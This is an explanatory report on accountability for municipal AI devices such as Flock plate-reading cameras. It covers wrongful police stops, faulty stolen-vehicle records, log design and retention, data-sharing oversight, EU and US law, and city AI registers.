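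A dispatcher checked the plate and found no record of a theft. The officer asked for a second check with the letter O in place of a zero, and the dispatcher again found nothing. The officer stopped the car anyway and drew a handgun, then recognised one of the teenagers and lowered it. The dispatcher later reported that the stolen plate belonged to a trailer.

The table lists what each party controls in a case like this, including records it should keep, whether or not it kept them in Gunnison.

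| Party | What it controlled | Record it should hold | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device maker | Lens, night exposure, choice of images to upload | Original image, time, camera faults | Whether the camera misread this plate or correctly read another |
| Model supplier | Plate-reading model and its confidence score | Model version, characters read, score | Whether the same version misreads other plates |
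| Operator | Who receives alerts and when they may act | Policy, training, outcome of past alerts | How often earlier alerts were wrong |
| Data-sharing agency | The stolen-vehicle entry | Plate, vehicle type, date, later changes | Whether the entry was right and up to date |
| Officer | Following, stopping, drawing a weapon | Radio calls, body camera video, written report | What the officer knew before the stop |

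The image matters most if the camera reads plates itself and uploads only text. If the camera then deletes or overwrites the image, people can only guess that it misread the plate, because the stolen trailer might really have passed a minute earlier.

Flock sells the camera and the plate-reading service together, so it appears to fill two of these roles. The operator's role was split. The county sheriff's office managed the Flock contract for itself and the police. The county commissioners approved notice to end the contract on 15 September, but the police were still acting on alerts twelve days later.

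The family says the police apologised and blamed the alert. The misreading was a cause, and the department has since stopped responding to Flock alerts. But the dispatcher's check worked, as the staff review did in Baltimore County, and the officer went ahead despite two negative answers. The department has to explain that decision, whichever company's camera sent the alert.

Flock also has to explain the error. It assigns each reading a confidence score and filters out weak matches, according to Police1's *Flock sets 7-day default for ALPR data, adds mandatory misuse safeguards*. The score for this plate would show whether the filter failed or the model gave a wrong reading a high score. The company also reports fewer than nine human-reported errors per million alerts, but that figure depends on people reporting errors. If they report only one in 100, the true rate is about 900 per million.

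### A correct reading of a wrong record

In other cases the camera reads the plate accurately but the list is wrong. On 28 June 2026, police in Plymouth, Minnesota, used four cars to box in a Range Rover that the motoring journalist Joel Feder was reviewing. Feder (2026), in *How Flock Cameras Wrongly Tracked Me for Days Over ‘Stolen’ Plates*, explains that the car had a New Jersey manufacturer's plate, 34 10 DTM, with the middle digits in smaller type. Jaguar Land Rover had lost a similar plate, 34 03 DTM, at a photo shoot in Los Angeles. The entry for the lost plate in the national crime database left out the small digits, so the cameras looked for 34 DTM.

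Flock's system accepted a plate that merely contained those characters. *On Flock License Plate Tracking Cameras* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a company spokesman as saying the system would have done so even if the 10 had been full-sized. Police had asked for partial matching because they sometimes have only part of a plate.

Plymouth Police Department's *Incident Report* (2026) records that the officer checked the alert by looking up 34DTM in the national database, and found an entry for a lost plate. But that entry had produced the alert, so the check repeated the error, much as cameras running the same model can all make the same mistake. The photograph on the officers' phones showed the full plate. Garrett Langley, Flock's chief executive, responded that officers must verify every alert before they act. Plymouth's experience suggests a more exact rule, that officers should compare the plate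 in the photograph with those on the car and in the database entry, character by character.

If the Los Angeles entry had been complete, or Flock had marked the match as partial, or the officers had compared the plates, the stop would probably not have happened. It makes little sense to ask what percentage each party caused. Responsibility for the correction is easier to assign, because the police in Los Angeles had to change their entry. Until they did, anyone driving a car with a similar plate was at risk, and Feder reports that cameras in Minnesota were tracking four others that week.

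Wrong entries are not rare. *Review of the Department's ALPR System and Use in the Field* (2026), by the Los Angeles Police Commission's Office of the Inspector General, examined alerts from cameras inside police cars over two months in 2025. Officers recovered a stolen vehicle in 337 cases. In another 161, the plate matched the list but the vehicle wasn't stolen, which is about one wrong entry for every two recoveries. The true ratio may differ, because the review also found that the department doesn't fully or accurately record what officers do after an alert.

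### What a useful log contains

A log should let an outsider reconstruct one decision without relying on anyone's memory. For the invented city's 500 cameras, an entry could contain the following, with assumed sizes:

| Field | Question it answers | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Time and camera number | Where and when did this happen? | 16 bytes |
| Hash of the model file | Which model gave the answer? | 32 bytes |
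| Settings version | Which threshold and map applied? | 8 bytes |
| Hash of the image | Is this the image the model analysed? | 32 bytes |
| Output and confidence | What did the model report? | 16 bytes |
| Database entry and its date | What did the system compare it with? | 16 bytes |
| Human action | Who reviewed it, and what did they do? | 50 bytes |
| Hash of the previous entry | Has anyone deleted or changed a line? | 32 bytes |

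The last field of each entry holds the hash of the previous entry, so if someone alters an entry, its hash no longer matches the copy in the next one. An intruder could recalculate the whole chain to hide the change, so the camera should send the latest hash every day to an independent body, such as the city auditor. The auditor then holds 32 bytes per camera per day and no data about drivers.

Each log entry takes about 200 bytes, so logging all 5 million vehicles a day would produce 1 gigabyte daily, or 365 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to store. Images take much more space. At an assumed 100 kilobytes each, one per vehicle would take 500 gigabytes a day, or about 90 terabytes over six months. Keeping the ten-second clips for the 5,500 daily flags would take about 5 terabytes.

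Devices that store images themselves run out of space quickly. The stolen Flock camera logged about 1.6 million images in 21 days. At the same assumed image size, that is 7.6 gigabytes a day, enough to fill 32 gigabytes in just over four days. If the camera then overwrote its oldest files, the evidence would be gone before most people could file a complaint. Sending the text log to a server, along with a copy of the image whenever an alert goes out, would prevent this and use little data.

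The privacy risk is harder to reduce. A complete log of plates, times and places records everyone's movements, and police, thieves and litigants will all want it. New Hampshire has one of the strictest state limits on keeping such data. Police there must delete a scan within three minutes unless an alert led to an arrest, a citation or another listed outcome. Read literally, the rule also requires police to delete the evidence of a wrongful stop, because such a stop usually ends without an arrest.

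A short retention period can also hurt innocent people by erasing evidence that could clear them. In San Diego, police arrested the occupants of an Alfa Romeo after a plate camera recorded a similar one. According to their lawyer in Times of San Diego, the recorded car was five miles away from them, so it could not have been theirs. One passenger spent nearly a month in jail. If the system had deleted the camera's record after seven days, Flock's new default, the defence might have lost its best evidence. Flock's planned "Evidence Mode" will let detectives preserve individual records, but in this case the suspects had the strongest reason to preserve one.

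A reasonable compromise is to delete entries within days if the vehicle caused no alert, and to keep the full entry and image for every alert for at least as long as a person has to complain or sue. In the 500-camera city, this means keeping detailed records on about one vehicle in 900. Anyone police stop should be able to have the record frozen. These records help only if someone reads them. The San Diego police, for example, had the time and place of the camera's record when they made the arrest.

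### Nodes that learn from one another

Kanjo and Aslanov propose systems in which it is much harder to identify the model that gave an answer. Each node keeps its own model, learns from the data it collects, and exchanges knowledge with nodes it encounters, without a central server. They argue that responsibility then becomes "inherently distributed" and that accountability can no longer be enforced "through a single control point". They add that many small devices lack the memory for detailed records, and that governance should aim to limit harm instead of enforcing perfect compliance.

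Suppose each of the 500 cameras merges its model with one other camera's every day. After one day a model carries the influence of two cameras, after two days up to four, and after nine days up to 512, more than the whole fleet. If a camera then starts to overlook cyclists, the error could have come from any camera in the city.

Logging the exchanges would help only partly. At ten merges a day, a list of which models each camera received would take less than a megabyte a year, but an investigator would need the models themselves to find out which merge caused the fault. Storing a 20-megabyte copy after each merge would take 73 gigabytes a year per camera, or about 37 terabytes a year for 500 cameras.

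The usual reply is that someone still chose the system, bought it and switched it on. This identifies who must explain and correct the harm. The city decided to let its cameras learn from others, and it could have limited the exchange to its own nodes, required a test of each merged model before use, or kept an approved model to return to. It can still do these things after an accident, without knowing which camera passed on the error.

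Holding a network's buyer accountable works less well for establishing cause and liability, because a city may have had no way to discover that a neighbouring node's model was faulty. It also works less well when the nodes have different owners. If a city camera learns from a delivery company's robots, nobody bought the whole network. Each owner can still answer for its own nodes, including the decision to let them learn from nodes it does not own.

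Kanjo and Aslanov partly concede the point, but elsewhere in the paper they write that each node keeps control of its own model and that local traceability preserves accountability. That traceability needs records that, by their own account, small devices often lack room to store. A city could therefore let a device learn in the field only if it can keep adequate logs, and run a fixed model on any device that can't. Since these systems are still a concept, this would burden cities little at present.

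### Who could search the data

Cities lost track of who was using their Flock data, even though the network has a central server, a contract and a company in charge. More than 2,000 agencies could access records from the cameras of Alpharetta, Georgia, according to Cox, who cites a WIRED investigation. These agencies included colleges, airports and the inspector general of a federal agency that manages government buildings.

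Neighbouring cities had similar arrangements. In Dunwoody, a resident's records request showed that the city shared its data with more than 1,800 agencies, but fewer than 500 of them shared theirs in return, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). City staff also found that the city's Flock contracts had conflicting terms. In an opinion article in the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Christopher Bruce of the American Civil Liberties Union of Georgia explains that a department can keep its data internal, share it with selected departments or its state, or accept the default of sharing with the whole national network. Departments that share nationally can also search nationally, which gives them a reason to choose the widest setting.

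The vendor's staff also have access. Flock sales employees opened Dunwoody's cameras, including one in a children's gymnastics room, to demonstrate the product to police elsewhere, according to 404 Media's *City Learns Flock Accessed Cameras in Children's Gymnastics Room*. The city renewed its contract with Flock despite this.

Los Angeles had less in writing than Dunwoody. About 1,500 of its police cars read plates with equipment from Axon, another company, and officers search those readings through Flock's software. The inspector general found no written agreement on how Flock must protect the data, and concluded that the extent of Flock's access to the data is unknown. An agreement on 50 cameras that Flock lent the city makes the city responsible for all acts and omissions involving the captured data, but has no terms for a breach that Flock causes. In 2020, California's state auditor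 had recommended better safeguards in the city's vendor contracts.

Each additional agency also brings more passwords that can be stolen. If 2,000 agencies had 50 accounts each and thieves obtained one password in 10,000 every year, outsiders could get into about ten of the 100,000 accounts annually. Multi-factor login, which requires something besides the password, such as a code from a phone, blocks most of these break-ins. Flock made it mandatory for all accounts only in August 2026, according to Police1, though many online banks had required it for years.

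Other controls arrived equally late. In April 2026, Flock began offering an optional tool that flags unusual searches, and more than a third of customers had adopted it by August. The tool will become mandatory by the end of the year, as will a case code for every search. Engadget's *Flock tries to make its cameras harder for cops to misuse* (2026) reports that Langley conceded "we got this one wrong" in making the check optional. The company said recent reviews with the tool were associated with the arrests of several officers, which is good evidence that reading the logs works. It also suggests that officers went undetected while no one was reading the logs.

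Formal oversight can catch such problems too, though sometimes slowly. The San Diego Police Department's *Revised Annual Report* (2025) discloses that other Californian forces could briefly search the department's data after the system launched. It also discloses that the department had shared data with federal and out-of-state agencies in a few serious cases, until guidance from the state's justice department led it to stop. In Los Angeles, police policy requires periodic audits, but the audit division had issued only one report, in 2022.

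### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover. The list includes safety components that manage road traffic and several uses of AI in policing and biometric identification.

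Providers of these systems must manage risks, check their training data, document the design, and build the systems to log events automatically. Operators must monitor the systems, report serious incidents, and assign trained people to oversee them. Both must keep the logs they control for at least six months. The Act prescribes the logs' contents in detail only for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the images that produced a match, and who verified the result.

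An ordinary plate reader doesn't clearly belong on the list, because a number plate is not biometric data. A police force in an EU city could therefore make Gunnison's mistake without breaching the high-risk duties. The list covers traffic systems, but the Act exempts them from the assessment of effects on fundamental rights and from the individual's right to an explanation.

The Law Enforcement Directive, an EU data protection law for police, fills part of the gap. It requires forces to log when staff consult or disclose personal data, who did so and, as far as possible, who received it. It does not require them to record which model read a number plate or what confidence score it gave.

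The Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products that connect to a network, with or without AI. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product. The rest of the Act applies from 11 December 2027. Products will then need secure default settings, a software bill of materials and free security updates, normally for at least five years. They must be able to record access to data and functions, and the owner must be able to erase all data permanently. These rules cover design, updating and part of removal, and they would have made it much harder to sell the Slovak cameras with undocumented remote access. The Act doesn't cover the model's accuracy, and it excludes vehicles because they have their own approval rules.

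The new Product Liability Directive determines who pays after an injury. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

Suppose a defective model in a traffic controller gives a green light to two crossing roads at once and a car hits a cyclist. The cyclist can claim the full amount from either the controller's maker or the company that supplied the model, and those two can argue afterwards about who bears it. A maker also remains liable for faults that arise after the sale while it still controls the product, including faults caused by updates or by missing security updates. A court deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of the product's ability to keep learning.

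Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if it refuses, they presume that the product was defective. This discourages companies from hiding logs but gives them less reason to create them, since a company cannot disclose a record that never existed. A court can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, which may help when logs were never created.

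The directive would do little for the family in Gunnison. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data. Fear, humiliation and an hour by the roadside don't qualify by themselves. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make it easier to sue over other harm from AI, but withdrew it in 2025. Claims against police forces depend on each country's own law.

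### American and other national law

The United States has no general AI law of this kind. More than a dozen states regulate police technologies such as plate readers, but the country has no consistent national framework, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Flock Safety tightens safeguards as states, cities question surveillance network* (2026). Constantin reports that two members of Congress announced the No FLOCK Act in September 2026, a bill that would tie highway funding to limits on the cameras.

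California's plate reader law, in force since 2016, is one of the more detailed laws of its kind. Agencies must publish a usage policy and record the time, user, search terms and purpose of each search. A person harmed by a violation can sue for at least $2,500. But like the European police directive, the law covers access to the data, so an agency could comply fully and still have no record of why a camera misread a plate or what the officer did next.

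Americans who sue over a wrongful stop usually claim that the officers or the city violated their constitutional rights. In *Green v. City and County of San Francisco* (2014), a federal appeals court ruled that a jury could find a stop unlawful when officers had relied on a plate reader without confirming its reading. Officers often have immunity unless earlier cases clearly established the right. A city is liable only if its own policy or custom caused the violation, so weak training and missing verification rules are important evidence.

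Taxpayers tend to pay when these systems contribute to police mistakes. Detroit agreed to pay $35,000 to a woman whom police handcuffed at her home, according to Atlanta Black Star (2025). Officers had used plate reader data to look for the type of car seen at a shooting, but had no matching plate. Aurora, Colorado, agreed to pay $1.9 million to a family whom officers had held at gunpoint because a reader confused their car with a stolen motorcycle from another state. A vendor has less financial reason to prevent such cases unless its contract with the city makes it share the cost.

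Vehicles have clearer rules. Waymo's faults led to recalls. Since July 2026, Californian police have also been able to issue a notice to the company when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, because there is no driver to fine. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which is not yet fully in force, makes an authorised company responsible for how each self-driving vehicle drives. German law requires the keeper of an autonomous vehicle to store its position, its software version and any commands sent from outside. That comes close to the log described above, and a legislature could require the same of a camera that triggers armed stops.

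| Law | Stages it mainly covers | Main gap for city devices |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Design, training, operation, updating | Ordinary plate readers; removal |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Design, updating, part of removal | Accuracy of the model; vehicles |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Injury at any later stage | Wrongful stops without injury |
| EU Law Enforcement Directive | Operation, through access logs | The model's version and output |
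| California's plate reader law | Operation, through access logs | The reading and the officer's action |
| US civil rights suits | Operation, after the harm | The vendor's part |
| US vehicle recalls | Updating | Everything except vehicles |

Installation gets the least attention in these laws. The AI Act requires systems to come with instructions and operators to follow them, but none of the laws clearly obliges anyone to check that a newly fitted camera points at the right stop line.

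Differences in the age of devices create a wider gap in accountability. Suppose that the 500-camera city is in the EU and bought its fleet in June 2026. The old product liability rules of 1985 will always apply to those cameras. The Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will apply only if someone substantially modifies them, although the manufacturer must report exploited flaws. If the cameras control traffic signals, the AI Act gives public authorities and their suppliers until August 2030 to make existing systems comply. If one camera breaks in 2028, its replacement will fall under the new rules while the other 499 remain under the old ones. A city can close most of this gap by writing the future requirements into its contracts now.

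### City AI registers

A register is a public list of the AI systems a city uses. Helsinki and Amsterdam opened theirs in September 2020, with entries that describe each system's purpose, data and human oversight and give a contact point. Amsterdam has also required organisations to report sensors in public places since December 2021, which is closer to what a passer-by needs. The AI Act will create an EU-wide database of high-risk systems, but police entries will go into a section closed to the public, and traffic systems will be registered only nationally.

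A register assigns responsibility, since a named office has to answer for each entry. But the city decides what to include, so it could be completely open about its parking app and leave out its fraud detection. In *Dutch Comfort* (2021), Corinne Cath and Fieke Jansen argued that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers cover a limited number of systems and risk becoming "ethics theater" that makes contested uses look normal.

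The experience with Flock supports their concern. Police1 reports that more than 1,500 agencies publish a transparency page, roughly 30% of the 5,000 or more law enforcement agencies Flock says it serves. None of the problems in Georgia or Los Angeles came to light through such a page. A resident's records request exposed Dunwoody's sharing, journalists exposed Alpharetta's, and an inspector general found the missing agreements in Los Angeles. San Diego's police disclosed their own lapses, but in an annual report they had to present to an outside board.

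*Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (Mushkani, 2026) proposes a register backed by stronger powers. Residents would sit on standing panels that record which criteria are disputed and can recommend that the city pause, revise or replace a system. Purchase contracts would support this, and officials would have defined authority to stop a system and restore an earlier version. The proposal draws on a three-year collaboration in Montréal on street images, and Mushkani excludes enforcement uses from the system built there. The city has not tested the panels' powers on cameras or signals.

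No published study appears to have measured whether a register led a city to correct or stop a system. A city could test its own register cheaply by having an auditor pick 50 cameras and sensors on the street at random, look each one up, and ask the named contact which model it runs and when that model last changed. The share of devices that get a correct answer within a week would be a better measure of the register than its number of entries.
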